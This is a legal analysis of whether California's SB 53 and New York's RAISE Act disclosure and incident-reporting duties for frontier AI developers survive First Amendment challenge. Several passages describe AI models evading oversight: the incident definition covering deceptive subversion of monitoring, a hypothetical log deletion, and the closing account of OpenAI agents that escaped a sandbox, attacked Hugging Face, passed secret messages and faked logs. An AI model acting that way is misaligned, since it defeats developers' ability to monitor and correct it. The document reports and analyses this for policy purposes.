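Most of these facts are like the information on a product label. A developer can supply them from its own records, and they describe a product when people are deciding whether to use it. They are therefore more closely connected to a transaction than the emissions reports that the Ninth Circuit treated as commercial speech.

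The states have a further advantage in defending the item on restrictions. Developers usually have terms of use already, and in *X Corp.* the Ninth Circuit suggested that a state could require a company to disclose its existing terms. The item does not require a developer to adopt any restrictions, and the word "generally" excludes privately negotiated contracts from the report.

Six of the seven items should pass *Zauderer* review easily because they cover facts nobody disputes, such as whether a model produces images. Under intermediate scrutiny, the state's lawyers would need to choose their justification more carefully. The whole report would be harder to defend as catastrophe prevention, because a list of supported languages does nothing to prevent a biological attack. California's legislative findings also mention protecting consumers, promoting competition and informing the public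 about what frontier models can do, which are better reasons for requiring these items. A hospital choosing a model, for example, would want to know whether it supports Spanish and whether the developer's terms forbid medical use.

A developer may publish the seven items inside a larger document, such as a system card or model card (technical reports that companies often issue with a new model). This keeps the burden small, but a customer may have to search a long document for one line about languages. A challenger could argue that a disclosure so hard to find does little to inform anyone. The state would respond that developers must publish the information "clearly and conspicuously".

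Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts SB 53's public report with the European Union's AI Act, which has developers make similar disclosures directly to regulators. A challenger could propose the European approach as a less burdensome alternative, but it would be a poor substitute because customers wouldn't see the disclosures.

Lawyers who advise developers have mostly treated this part of the report as routine compliance work. Davis Wright Tremaine, ZwillGen and Latham & Watkins all describe its contents without raising a free-speech objection. Davis Wright Tremaine warns that both laws could be "prime targets" for a federal challenge, but it means the statutes as a whole. ZwillGen expects laws of this kind to shape contracts, investors' background checks and customers' expectations. If they do, a state could cite that as evidence that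 the reports matter in real transactions.

### Intended uses

A developer can look up a model's release date, but it has to choose which intended uses to list. Frontier models are general-purpose by definition, so no list could be complete. The developer may also worry about how others will read the list. Federal regulators consider a product's intended use when they decide whether it is a medical device, and someone harmed by a model might quote the list in a lawsuit.

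When the Ninth Circuit heard the climate case in January 2026, the judges asked about the difference between standardized factual data and narrative that depends on judgment, according to Mondaq's *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument*. A challenger would argue that a statement of a model's intended uses is narrative.

The state has a good answer because the item concerns the developer's own intentions. A developer can say what it built a model to do without predicting anything, unlike a company reporting under SB 261. The developer also chooses the wording, whereas the content-moderation law in *X Corp.* supplied politically charged categories. "A general-purpose assistant for writing, coding and research" would probably be enough. In the Oregon case, the Ninth Circuit upheld a more demanding requirement to explain prices.

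This defense depends on reading the words narrowly. The state would be asking a developer to predict other people's behavior if it expected a list of likely misuses, or if an attorney general sought a penalty because the developer had left out a use that customers discovered themselves. A court that found the item invalid could remove it and leave the other six in force, because each is numbered separately and none depends on another.

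Supported languages raise a smaller version of the problem. A model may write passable Welsh even though its developer never tested it in Welsh. The developer can avoid a dispute by listing only the languages it will vouch for.

### Free models and open weights

Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, often for free. The definition of "deploy" covers these releases because it includes making a model available for copying or modification and doesn't mention a sale. A developer that gives away a frontier model therefore owes the same report as one that charges for access.

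But the report's connection to a transaction is weaker when an open model is free to download, because the user may never deal with the developer again. In the climate case, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued for defining commercial speech narrowly, based on transactions, Mondaq reports. If a court adopted that definition, a developer could argue that describing a free download is not commercial speech. If that argument succeeded, strict scrutiny would apply even to the list of languages. The state would have trouble satisfying that standard because officials could download the model, test it in different languages and compile the list themselves.

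For most companies, this argument should fail under current Ninth Circuit law. A download usually comes with a license that permits use of the model on certain terms. That is a transaction even if the model is free, and the required disclosure of restrictions mostly repeats the license terms. Companies also give models away for business reasons, such as attracting customers to paid services. Judge Bernal's reasoning in the xAI case, that disclosures help people choose between models, applies to free models too. But he was considering a company with paying customers, so his decision doesn't settle the question for a developer without them.

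The hardest case for a state would be a nonprofit laboratory that sells nothing and publishes a model's weights as a contribution to science. It could cite *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), in which the Supreme Court refused to apply a lighter test to disclosures that were bound up with charities' fully protected appeals for money. The laboratory would argue that the state's seven items are similarly bound up with its research. It might add that the weights are speech, citing *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That reasoning fits weights less well, since people don't read them to learn what their author thinks. The state could also answer *Riley* by noting that the laboratory can put the seven items on a separate page and leave its research paper unchanged.

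A laboratory like this would struggle to establish standing to sue because it would probably fall below the revenue threshold for civil penalties. A large company could show a credible threat of enforcement much more easily, but it would usually have a commercial motive for releasing a model for free.

People who adapt an open model should rarely have to publish a report. The computing threshold counts the original training run and later modifications, but the more natural reading is that a hobbyist who makes small changes to a downloaded model doesn't inherit the first developer's computing total. On that reading, free releases without any commercial motive are a small share of what the duty covers, so they would support a challenge by one developer better than a challenge to the duty as a whole.

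### What a developer can redact

Both laws let a developer redact a transparency report or safety framework where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and must keep the redacted information for five years.

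A developer that removes a passage on how its software detects requests for help with weapons could write that it has withheld technical details of a safeguard to protect public safety. It wouldn't have to explain how the safeguard works, and it could say less if even this notice would help an attacker.

The developer first decides what to redact, because neither law requires anyone to approve redactions in advance. An attorney general who thought a company had removed too much could sue, arguing that the published document was not "compliant". Neither statute specifies who would have to prove that a redaction was necessary or gives officials a routine right to inspect the full text. ZwillGen warns companies against redacting so much that their disclosures lose their value. Latham & Watkins is more concerned that companies will reveal proprietary information by accident, and recommends a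 review before publication.

The required explanation of a redaction is also compelled speech, but a company would gain little by challenging it. The explanation is a short factual statement about the company's own document, and the law already lets the company be vague where detail would do harm.

The rule helps a company much less if it objects to speaking at all. It has no exception for information that is embarrassing, uncertain or open to misinterpretation. A developer that doesn't want to state its model's intended uses can't redact them for that reason, so the rule doesn't weaken its free-speech claim.

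### How much of the trade-secret objection remains

xAI's trade-secret claim against AB 2013 depends on that law forcing it to publish something valuable. The seven descriptive items offer almost nothing to build such a claim on. Customers learn most of these facts as soon as they start using a model, and the report isn't due any earlier than the release.

The redaction rule lets a developer remove whatever is necessary to protect any trade secrets that might remain in the larger report, and publishing a passage that contains no trade secret takes none from the developer. A dispute would therefore usually be about whether the developer applied the statute correctly, which a court could decide without reaching the Takings Clause. AI developers also get stronger protection than Oregon's drug manufacturers, who must give the state their secrets and rely on officials not to post them. An AI developer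 keeps the redacted text unless the state obtains it in an investigation or lawsuit, where a judge could order it sealed.

Some risk remains, because describing a redaction could give competitors a hint, and a company might misjudge what a court would accept as a trade secret. Those are reasons to challenge a particular enforcement action, but they would not justify blocking the duty for everyone.

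In its case against California over AB 2013, xAI could cite SB 53 as proof that the state can require transparency while protecting trade secrets, and ask why AB 2013 doesn't do the same.

### An example from GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex, the February 2026 model at the center of the dispute over OpenAI's framework, shows how required and voluntary statements can appear in the same document. The table covers the model's basic description and OpenAI's public explanation of why it had not applied extra safeguards. It assumes that the model met the definition of a new or substantially modified frontier model.

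| Information | Required by SB 53? |
|---|---|
| The model came out in February 2026 | Yes, though the report must give the release date itself |
| Its purpose is writing software | Yes, as an intended use |
| Tests did not show that it could work independently for long periods | Yes, in summary, if the tests were part of a catastrophic-risk assessment under the framework |
| OpenAI has no definitive way to measure that ability and relies on substitute tests | Probably not as a separate item, though omitting it could make the summary misleading |
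| The framework requires extra safeguards only when high cyber risk and long-range autonomy occur together | Probably not, because this interprets the framework and doesn't describe a step taken under it |
| The framework's wording is ambiguous | No |

The first two rows fall under the duty that every frontier developer shares. A smaller company releasing the same model would have had to publish only those and the other five descriptive items. OpenAI had to disclose more because it is a large frontier developer, but the law did not require it to admit that its framework was unclear.

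OpenAI could not base a compelled-speech claim on statements it volunteered. The ban on false or misleading statements would still cover them, so a cautious lawyer might advise a developer to publish only the seven items and the required summaries. California encourages developers to disclose more but gives them no extra protection if the additional material turns out to be wrong.

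## Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments

Large frontier developers must include in their transparency reports a summary of what they found when they assessed whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe. They must also send the state periodic summaries of the risk from using their own models in-house. Both duties can require a company to write about disasters that have never happened, which makes them the disclosures most like the reports required by SB 261, the climate-risk law that the Ninth Circuit found likely unconstitutional in November 2026.

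### Public and confidential summaries

The public summaries must cover four subjects, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk that the developer conducted under its safety framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which outside evaluators were involved;
- other steps the developer took to follow its framework for that model.

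A state can easily defend requiring a developer to disclose its use of outside evaluators. Whom the developer hired and what they tested are facts about its own work, and so is having hired nobody, though it may not want to admit that. The steps it took are also mostly factual. Requiring it to disclose results is harder to defend, because the result of a risk assessment can be a number, an opinion about what the number means, or both.

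Developers must send their summaries of risk from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they give the office in writing. The office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. An earlier version of the bill would have made information about these risks public, but lawmakers made the reporting confidential as one of several concessions to opponents.

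New York's amended RAISE Act imposes both duties on the same large developers and also keeps the periodic summaries confidential, so the two states' duties raise nearly the same free-speech questions.

### Whether the laws compel an assessment

Read alone, the provisions on summaries only require a large developer to summarize the catastrophic-risk assessments it chooses to conduct. The public duty covers assessments that a developer conducts under its framework, and the confidential duty covers "any assessment" of risk from internal use, which allows for there being none. Latham & Watkins went somewhat further than the text of these provisions when it advised companies that large developers "must conduct assessments" of catastrophic risk.

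The obligation to assess comes from the framework duty, because a developer must implement the protocols in its framework and could hardly do that without ever assessing a model. New York's wording is slightly more demanding, which makes it even harder to treat assessment as optional.

Both laws are best read as requiring some assessment but letting the developer decide what to test, how thoroughly, and what result would be worrying. Latham & Watkins is therefore right about the practical effect, although neither law sets a minimum standard for the assessment.

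If developers were free to skip catastrophic-risk assessments, a summary would only describe a company's existing practice, which the panel in *X Corp.* suggested a state could require. But the least careful developers would have the least to publish, so the state would struggle to show that the duty does much good. If developers must assess their models, the summaries are more useful, but a challenger can argue that the state is making companies form and publish an opinion on a contested subject. The Ninth Circuit objected for a similar reason to California's requirement that businesses report on risks to children.

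Running a test is mostly conduct, which a state can require more easily than speech. A challenger would therefore have a stronger case against the requirement that developers write down their conclusions than against the requirement to test.

California might still cite the committee staff's phrase "whether and how" to support the narrower reading, but it lost with a very similar argument in the climate case. Pillsbury reports that the state said SB 261 concerned "whether and how" companies assess climate-related financial risk and did not dictate any view of that risk. According to Morrison Foerster, the majority found that the law made companies express value-laden judgments within a framework prescribed by the state.

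A federal judge would have to predict how the California Supreme Court would read SB 53. The Ninth Circuit could ask that court directly, through a procedure called certification, but a federal trial judge could not. A reading that lets developers decline to assess risk would make the summary requirement easier to defend against a First Amendment challenge, but the summaries would lose much of their value.

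### How close SB 261 is

Mondaq's *District Court Rejects First Amendment Challenge To California Climate Disclosure Requirements* explains that a company's SB 261 report must be consistent with the Task Force on Climate-Related Financial Disclosures framework, which covers governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets.

The table compares that report with SB 53's public summaries.

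| Question | SB 261 report | SB 53 public summary | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the company predict? | How climate change could affect its finances, including through new laws, lawsuits and damage to its reputation | Whether its model could contribute to mass casualties or billion-dollar damage | Strong for conclusions, weak for test results |
| Whose conduct matters? | Largely that of governments, litigants and customers | The developer's and its model's, and often that of people who might misuse the model | Partial |
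| Over what period? | Decades, according to the law's challengers | No stated period, but the risk must be foreseeable | Partial |
| What must it say about mitigation? | Measures to reduce and adapt to the risk | Steps taken under its own framework | Strong |
| Who is the audience? | The public, especially investors | The public, including customers and investors | Strong, though the summary accompanies a product's release |

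The comparison with SB 261 is strongest for conclusions about risk. National Law Review describes the judgments that SB 261 required as "predictive, subjective, and potentially ideological". A developer's opinion that its model is unlikely to help a terrorist is predictive and at least partly subjective. It is less obviously ideological, but the committee's staff acknowledged "considerable disagreement among experts" about the risk from rogue or deceptive AI.

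The comparison with SB 261 fails for test results. The challengers said that law made companies analyze how governments and customers might react to climate risks decades from now, according to Legal Newsline's *Court puts half of CA biz emissions reporting regime on hold*. No company can measure those reactions today, but a developer can give its model 200 biology problems and count the correct answers. The count is a fact about the company's own product, much as last year's fuel use is a fact about its operations.

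SB 53 also differs from SB 261 in that it concerns harm a company's product could do to other people, rather than harm outside events could do to the company. This difference helps the state because governments have long required warnings about dangerous products. A challenger could cite the cancer warnings that courts struck down because scientists disagreed about the danger. But the laws requiring those warnings made sellers repeat the government's message, whereas SB 53 lets a developer publish its own conclusion, even if it concludes that its model is safe.

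SB 261 was also much broader. It applied even to companies that had never spoken publicly about climate issues or sold products in California, according to Gibson Dunn, the law firm that won the 2025 injunction against it. SB 53 covers a handful of companies that built the AI models whose risks they must describe. But SB 53 puts far more pressure on a company to speak, because its penalties can reach $1 million per violation, while SB 261's were capped at $50,000 a year.

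The challengers to California's climate laws could also point to evidence of hostility. Legal Newsline reports that their filings accused the laws' supporters of wanting to "embarrass" businesses. The committee's staff, however, described SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" that uses transparency to promote safety and accountability. A developer would have trouble using that description to show that lawmakers wanted to shame developers.

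A duty to disclose predictions is not necessarily unconstitutional. FBT Gibbons notes that Judge Otis Wright, the trial judge in the climate case, thought SB 261's narrative reports would likely survive intermediate scrutiny. The appeals court disagreed because it classified the reports as noncommercial speech and applied strict scrutiny. If a court classified the AI summaries as commercial speech, even some of the predictions in them could survive.

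### One summary in three sentences

Suppose a developer releases a new model with this invented summary:

- "The model solved 61 percent of the problems on our virology test."
- "We judged that it fell below our threshold for expert-level help with biological weapons."
- "We released it because the remaining risk was acceptable."

A court would probably treat a virology test score as commercial speech, because the developer can take the figure from its records and publishes it when customers are deciding whether to use the model. Under intermediate scrutiny, the state could argue that the score helps investors and business customers judge the product, and that publishing one number is a small burden for a company that has already run the test. The challenger would argue that few customers care about virology, but the state wouldn't need to show that all of them do. The requirement to publish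 the score would probably survive.

Strict scrutiny would be much harder to satisfy. Preventing a biological attack is a compelling interest, but the state would have to show that publishing the score helps prevent one and that no less restrictive method would work as well. It could argue that only the developer can test the model before release or without its safeguards. But a court could still decide that giving the score privately to the state would be enough.

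The state would call the threshold judgment a report of a past decision, because the developer compared a score with a threshold it had chosen itself. Oregon's drug-price law similarly makes companies explain decisions they have already made. The challenger would call the judgment a forecast of what a stranger could do with the model's help, and would argue that the developer has a threshold only because the law requires one.

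Either side could win the argument over which test applies. The sentence would have a fair chance of surviving intermediate scrutiny, because customers learn more from a score if they know how the developer interpreted it. It would probably fail strict scrutiny, since the state could require scores without requiring opinions about them.

A developer that justifies releasing a model by calling its risk "acceptable" is predicting how likely the harm is and judging how much risk is worth taking. In the climate case, the majority objected to making companies say how climate change should influence their business strategy. A duty to publish this justification would be similar, so a court would probably apply strict scrutiny and strike it down.

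The state would have one useful precedent, a 2023 Fifth Circuit case. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that the court applied *Zauderer* review to a federal rule requiring companies to disclose why they bought back their own shares. It rejected the free-speech claim, although it found other legal faults with the rule. A company's reason for a decision can therefore count as a fact about the company, even if others think the reason is bad. But a share buyback is itself a financial transaction, and judges in California wouldn't have to follow the Fifth Circuit.

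California can avoid most of this dispute because SB 53 doesn't clearly require a developer to explain why it approved a release. The developer must summarize its results and the steps it took under its framework, so it could write that senior staff reviewed the results before approving the release, without giving their reasons. An attorney general defending the law should concede early that the reasons aren't required, since that removes the part of the summary most like what SB 261 requires.

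A court could also allow the state to require test scores but not opinions. SB 53's severability clause could permit this because it covers invalid applications of a provision. New York's clause doesn't mention applications, so a challenger there could argue that the duty to summarize "results" must be upheld or struck down as a whole. A judge could still limit an injunction to the disclosure of opinions.

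### What commentators have said

No commentary published through November 2026 appears to name the risk summaries as the weakest duty in SB 53 or RAISE. Sokhansanj and Arnold come closest when they advise requiring facts rather than judgments, which implies that a developer's conclusions about risk would be among the harder disclosures to defend. But they don't apply this advice to SB 53's summaries, and they reject the idea that AI transparency laws are doomed.

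No commentator seems to have argued directly that the risk summaries are safe from constitutional challenge. Latham & Watkins's alert raises no free-speech objection to them, but this is weak evidence for the states because law firms write such alerts to help clients comply with a law, not to predict whether it will survive in court. Judge Wright's decision on SB 261 supported the states more strongly, but the appeals court has since reversed it.

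### Narrower alternatives

Alternatives would matter most if a court applied strict scrutiny to the AI summaries. It could consider at least seven.

California could encourage developers to publish assessments voluntarily, perhaps by favoring those that do when it awards government contracts. The state's answer is that voluntary reports leave gaps. It lost with that argument when defending SB 261, where it said that inconsistent reports forced investors to spend resources assessing risk. To do better with SB 53, it would need examples of inadequate disclosure, as it would for the framework duty.

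The U.S. Chamber of Commerce proposed relying on existing fraud laws as an alternative to the climate laws, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). A developer could add that California's suit against OpenAI already relies on such a law. The state could persuasively answer that fraud law can punish a company for a false statement about biological risk, but usually can't make a silent company disclose what it knows.

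Government officials could buy access to a released model, test it and publish the scores. But customers would already have the model by then, and officials would usually be testing it with its safeguards on. To do more, they would need the developer's cooperation or a law compelling access, and such a law could be more intrusive than one requiring a summary.

An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers dropped that requirement in response to opponents' concerns. An auditor could publish its own findings, so the developer would not have to express an opinion. The developer would still have to open its records and probably pay for the audit. The state could fairly describe this as a heavier burden overall than publishing a summary, though strict scrutiny mainly concerns the burden on speech.

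Direct regulation, which the majority in the climate case suggested for emissions, is harder to apply to AI because regulators can measure emissions in tons but have no comparable unit for catastrophic risk. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment that the committee's staff quoted, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules might prove useless, while waiting could leave society unprepared. California could argue that the summaries give lawmakers evidence they need before they can write sensible safety standards. This is one of its better arguments, provided it can show how officials use the summaries.

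California already lets developers report confidentially on internal use, so a challenger could argue that confidential reports would also suffice when a model is released. Such reports would not inform customers and investors, but they might help prevent disasters just as well as public summaries, and could include details that a developer would redact from a public version. A state that justifies public summaries only as a way to prevent catastrophes would therefore weaken its defense of them.

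A law could require test results, the methods used and the role of outside evaluators, but leave out the developer's opinion of the risk. This would probably be the hardest alternative for a state to reject, because the current summaries already include those facts. The state could argue that raw scores mislead people. For example, a model's score of 61 percent is more alarming if human experts score 40 percent than if they score 95. But the experts' score is also a fact, so a law could require that too.

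Tests for some dangers don't yield a useful score, as OpenAI found with long-range autonomy. For such risks, a rule that required only facts could leave readers with several ambiguous results and no explanation from the people who know the model best. That would be a real loss, but a court applying strict scrutiny might accept it to avoid making a company publish an opinion. If the court struck down only the requirement to publish conclusions, the states would keep much of the duty's value.

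### Risks from internal use

The confidential summaries cover models that a developer uses itself, for instance to write software or conduct research. They concern the company's own conduct more directly than the public summaries do, because these models can cause harm without a customer misusing them. The developer usually controls which staff can use a model, what systems it can reach and how closely anyone monitors it.

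These summaries have little connection to a transaction, because they don't accompany a product and customers and investors never see them. A court that followed the climate ruling could classify them as noncommercial speech and apply strict scrutiny. Secrecy doesn't remove the First Amendment problem, so the state would have to argue that a confidential report to a safety agency should face a different test from a public statement.

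If strict scrutiny did apply, the state could justify these summaries more easily than the public ones. Outsiders can't buy access to an unreleased model, so the government couldn't test one without the developer's cooperation. A private filing wouldn't be a less restrictive alternative, because these summaries are already filed privately. The state could also cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as a concrete example of harm from a developer's in-house activity.

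The same distinction between facts and conclusions would still matter. A developer can report as fact that its agents tried to bypass a security control 14 times in a month, but saying that they are unlikely to cause a catastrophe next month requires a prediction. The state would have a fairly good defense of a duty to report the attempts, but it would have more trouble justifying a duty to make the prediction.

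Developers have less reason to challenge this duty than the public one. A confidential summary doesn't embarrass a company in front of its customers, and the company can set any reasonable schedule. It also doesn't have to write a summary if it has made no assessment, to the extent that its framework allows that. A developer that feared leaks, or expected an attorney general to use the summaries against it, would have more reason to sue.

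## Reports of critical safety incidents

Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. Like the summaries of risk from internal use, these reports are confidential. But they deal mostly with facts about a past event, which makes them easier to defend. The definition of a critical safety incident is the weak point, because one part requires a developer to judge how dangerous its own model has become.

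### What counts as an incident

The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) lists four kinds of incident:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

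California and Illinois define the term identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*.

A developer must report the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model if even one person is injured, but not if nobody is hurt. The catastrophic risk category requires mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. Only the deception category covers events that harm no one. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains that late amendments to SB 53 limited some categories to incidents that cause harm.

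Several summaries make the definition of a critical safety incident look wider than it is. ZwillGen includes behavior that "materially risks" death, and the Future of Privacy Forum includes loss of control that causes major property damage. SB 53's whistleblower rules use a separate definition, reproduced by FindLaw, that does count some property damage, but that definition doesn't determine what a developer must report to the state.

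### Deadlines, contents and secrecy

The table compares California's section 22757.13, as reproduced by the legal research site CounselStack, with the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026).

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| General deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one did |
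| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient of the general report | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | New AI office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Public-records law | Report exempt | Report exempt |
| Whom the state may share it with | The Legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies | Other governmental entities |
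| Yearly summary by the state | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 |

The 24-hour warning goes to whichever authority suits the emergency, such as the police, which may not be the office that receives the general report.

New York's two triggers could produce different deadlines if a developer learns worrying facts on Monday but doesn't decide until Friday that they amount to an incident. The statute doesn't specify which date counts, but a cautious company would use Monday, because counting from Friday would let it delay a report by putting off its decision. Like New York's law, California's vetoed SB 1047 had a 72-hour deadline, which the state lengthened to 15 days in SB 53.

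The reporting form in each state must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report. Members of the public can also report incidents, and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal where they and developers can do so confidentially.

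California must anonymize and aggregate its yearly summary, and New York must do the same with the incident information in its own. Both states must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. California's first summary is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Anonymity may offer little protection because there are so few frontier developers. If the summary lists one incident in a month when the press covered one, readers will guess which company reported it.

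### Compelled filings that only the government sees

The states' best precedent on confidentiality comes from the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Investment managers with at least $100 million in certain securities must report their holdings every quarter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which usually publishes them. A hedge fund called Full Value wanted to keep its holdings secret, and it objected even to giving the SEC the information the agency needed to consider that request. In *Full Value Advisors, LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, Judge Brown (2011) rejected the fund's free-speech claim because the agency was the only audience for the information. She compared the requirement to reporting income to the tax authorities. The government needed to show only that the filing was a rational means of achieving its goal, an easier standard than intermediate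 scrutiny.

This reasoning applies well to incident reports. A developer that privately tells an emergency agency about an injury isn't endorsing the state's views or joining a public debate, and it can find most of the information it must report in its own records. A duty to publish a forecast of catastrophe, by contrast, makes a company address the public about something nobody can yet verify.

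In 2014 the same court held that an SEC rule on "conflict minerals" violated the First Amendment, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *National Ass'n of Manufacturers v. Securities & Exchange Commission* (2014). The rule required some companies to state publicly that their products had not been found free of minerals that finance armed groups in central Africa. That statement differs from the filing in *Full Value* because it was addressed to the public and carried a moral stigma.

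*Full Value* would also help the states against a trade-secret claim. The right to redact covers frameworks and transparency reports but not incident reports, so a developer might have to give the state information that the developer considers secret. Brown held that giving information to an agency that must protect it doesn't destroy its value and isn't a taking. She also refused to consider objections to public disclosure before the SEC had decided whether to disclose anything. A developer that sued now over what a state might later do with its report could lose for the same reason.

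Keeping reports confidential doesn't by itself make a reporting duty constitutional. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities give the attorney general the names of their major donors, even though the state promised to keep them secret. The justices in the majority disagreed about which test applied, but they agreed that the rule had to be narrowly tailored. California had collected names from tens of thousands of charities, rarely used them to start investigations, and accidentally posted many of the confidential forms online.

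There are good grounds for distinguishing incident reports from the donor disclosures in the charity case. Donors have a right to associate privately, and many feared harassment if their names became known, but an incident report doesn't reveal anyone's political associations. It also follows a specific event, so the state isn't collecting information from every company in case it proves useful. California and New York both require officials to review each report. These grounds would weaken if an agency leaked the reports or left them unread.

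*NetChoice v. Bonta* is a harder problem for California because the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to confidential reports in that case. The state would argue that those reports called for opinions about other people's speech, while an incident report is an ordinary regulatory filing, like a tax return.

If the judge refused, the report would probably be noncommercial speech because it isn't connected to any sale. The state would still have a reasonable chance of satisfying strict scrutiny. The report is already private and short, and the developer may be the only one who knows what happened. Voluntary reporting is a poor alternative because it depends on companies admitting their own failures. In July 2026, KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and that other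 developers' silence didn't prove they had none. Meta disclosed one soon afterward.

The state could also argue, as it could for the risk summaries, that lawmakers need evidence before they choose stronger policies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes gathering that evidence as an aim of SB 53. In the Senate's floor analysis, the bill's supporters also justify mandatory reports as a way to gather evidence, and they call the incidents "tightly defined". That phrase would help the state show narrow tailoring, although it fits three branches of the definition better than the fourth.

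### A comparison with hospitals

California hospitals have a similar duty to report certain "adverse events" to the state within five days, or within 24 hours if there is a continuing urgent threat to people's safety. The law firm Alston & Bird compares AI incident reporting with reporting in workplace safety, drug trials and chemical plants, and concludes that state rules requiring it may not violate the First Amendment. The firm is less confident about SB 53's transparency disclosures, because they cover more information that companies have traditionally kept internal, such as risk assessments and mitigation plans.

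The comparison with hospital reporting helps the states because few people would consider a hospital's report of a patient's injury a political statement. A court that struck down the incident-reporting duties would have to explain why a similar report from an AI developer deserves much more First Amendment protection.

But the hospital law describes most events far more precisely. The CounselStack copy includes severe pressure ulcers that a patient acquires after admission, and death or serious disability associated with an electric shock, except in planned treatments. One item on newborns defines the condition it covers as a bilirubin level above 30 milligrams per deciliter. A nurse can tell from a chart whether most of these events happened.

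Despite this detail, the California Department of Public Health called the hospital statutes "ambiguous and subject to interpretation". It proposed regulations to define their terms in ways that hospitals would probably already know. New York's new office, unlike California's, has general rulemaking power, so it could publish examples of reportable incidents before the state seeks its first penalty.

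### Deception and increased risk

The deception branch is the hardest to defend because a developer can't tell whether it applies just by looking up what happened. If a model deletes a log file while trying to finish a task, for example, the developer has to answer at least three questions to know whether it must report the deletion.

The developer must first decide whether the deletion was a deceptive technique to subvert monitoring or a clumsy way to free up disk space. It must then decide whether the test was "designed to elicit this behavior". A test of whether models tamper with logs clearly is, but a general test of programming ability probably isn't. Finally, it must decide whether the event demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". The statutes don't specify the baseline, which could be the risk from the developer's previous model or the risk the developer had estimated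 before the incident.

Arnold and Llerena object that a developer may need a full investigation to answer such questions, although the purpose of a report is to help the government find out what happened. Their policy objection also supports a legal defense. A company facing a penalty for not reporting could argue that the law didn't give it fair notice, as xAI argues about the training-data law. New York's reasonable-belief trigger doesn't solve this problem, because a developer can have every relevant fact and still not know whether the increase in risk is material.

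A vagueness challenge to the whole duty would probably fail, because the duty clearly applies in many cases. If someone steals a model and uses it to injure a person, the developer knows it must report. Vagueness is a more promising defense against a penalty for failing to report an ambiguous act of deception. A judge could then reject the penalty and leave the duty in force.

The state could cite a large developer's own safety framework against it. A developer whose model had just crossed one of the framework's capability thresholds would struggle to claim that it didn't know what "increased risk" meant.

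The deception branch also raises a free-speech objection. Because a report must give the reasons an event qualifies, a developer filing under this branch has to say, in effect, that its model has made a catastrophe more likely. That is a contested judgment about the future, even though the event has already happened. A developer could qualify that statement by writing that it is filing as a precaution and doesn't concede that the definition applies, which neither law forbids. If a court still upheld the objection, it could strike down the requirement to give reasons, or the deception branch alone, and leave the duty to report injuries intact.

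### The Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began during an internal test of how well OpenAI's agents could hack. The incident caused no known injuries.

The branches on stolen weights and loss of control don't apply because both require death or injury. The known financial losses were far below $1 billion, so the catastrophic-risk branch doesn't apply either. OpenAI therefore had to report the intrusion to California only if it fell under the deception branch.

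Writing soon after OpenAI's disclosure, Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have used deceptive techniques, but public accounts at the time didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, an independent report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Faking logs is much easier to describe as subverting a developer's monitoring than the conduct in the earlier accounts.

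The exception for evaluations covers only a test designed to elicit "this behavior", which most naturally means deceiving the developer. OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, so the exception probably does not apply, although KQED reported that the law expressly excludes this kind of test. Arnold and Llerena also doubt that the exception applies because, as far as they knew, nobody had designed the test to produce an attack on a real company.

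The hardest requirement to meet is a material increase in catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena point out that the intrusion caused limited financial harm and fell far short of a mass-casualty event. The state could answer that the requirement concerns what an incident reveals about future risk more than the damage it caused. Agents that escape, coordinate and falsify their logs have shown abilities that could contribute to a much worse attack. Both readings are plausible, so a court would have trouble penalizing a company for choosing the one that didn't require a report.

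California officials have made a penalty even less likely. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The office later said SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Snow spoke before METR published its findings, and the attorney general doesn't have to share his view. But OpenAI could fairly argue that it had no clear way to know it had to report the intrusion, since even the agency that receives the reports thought it didn't.

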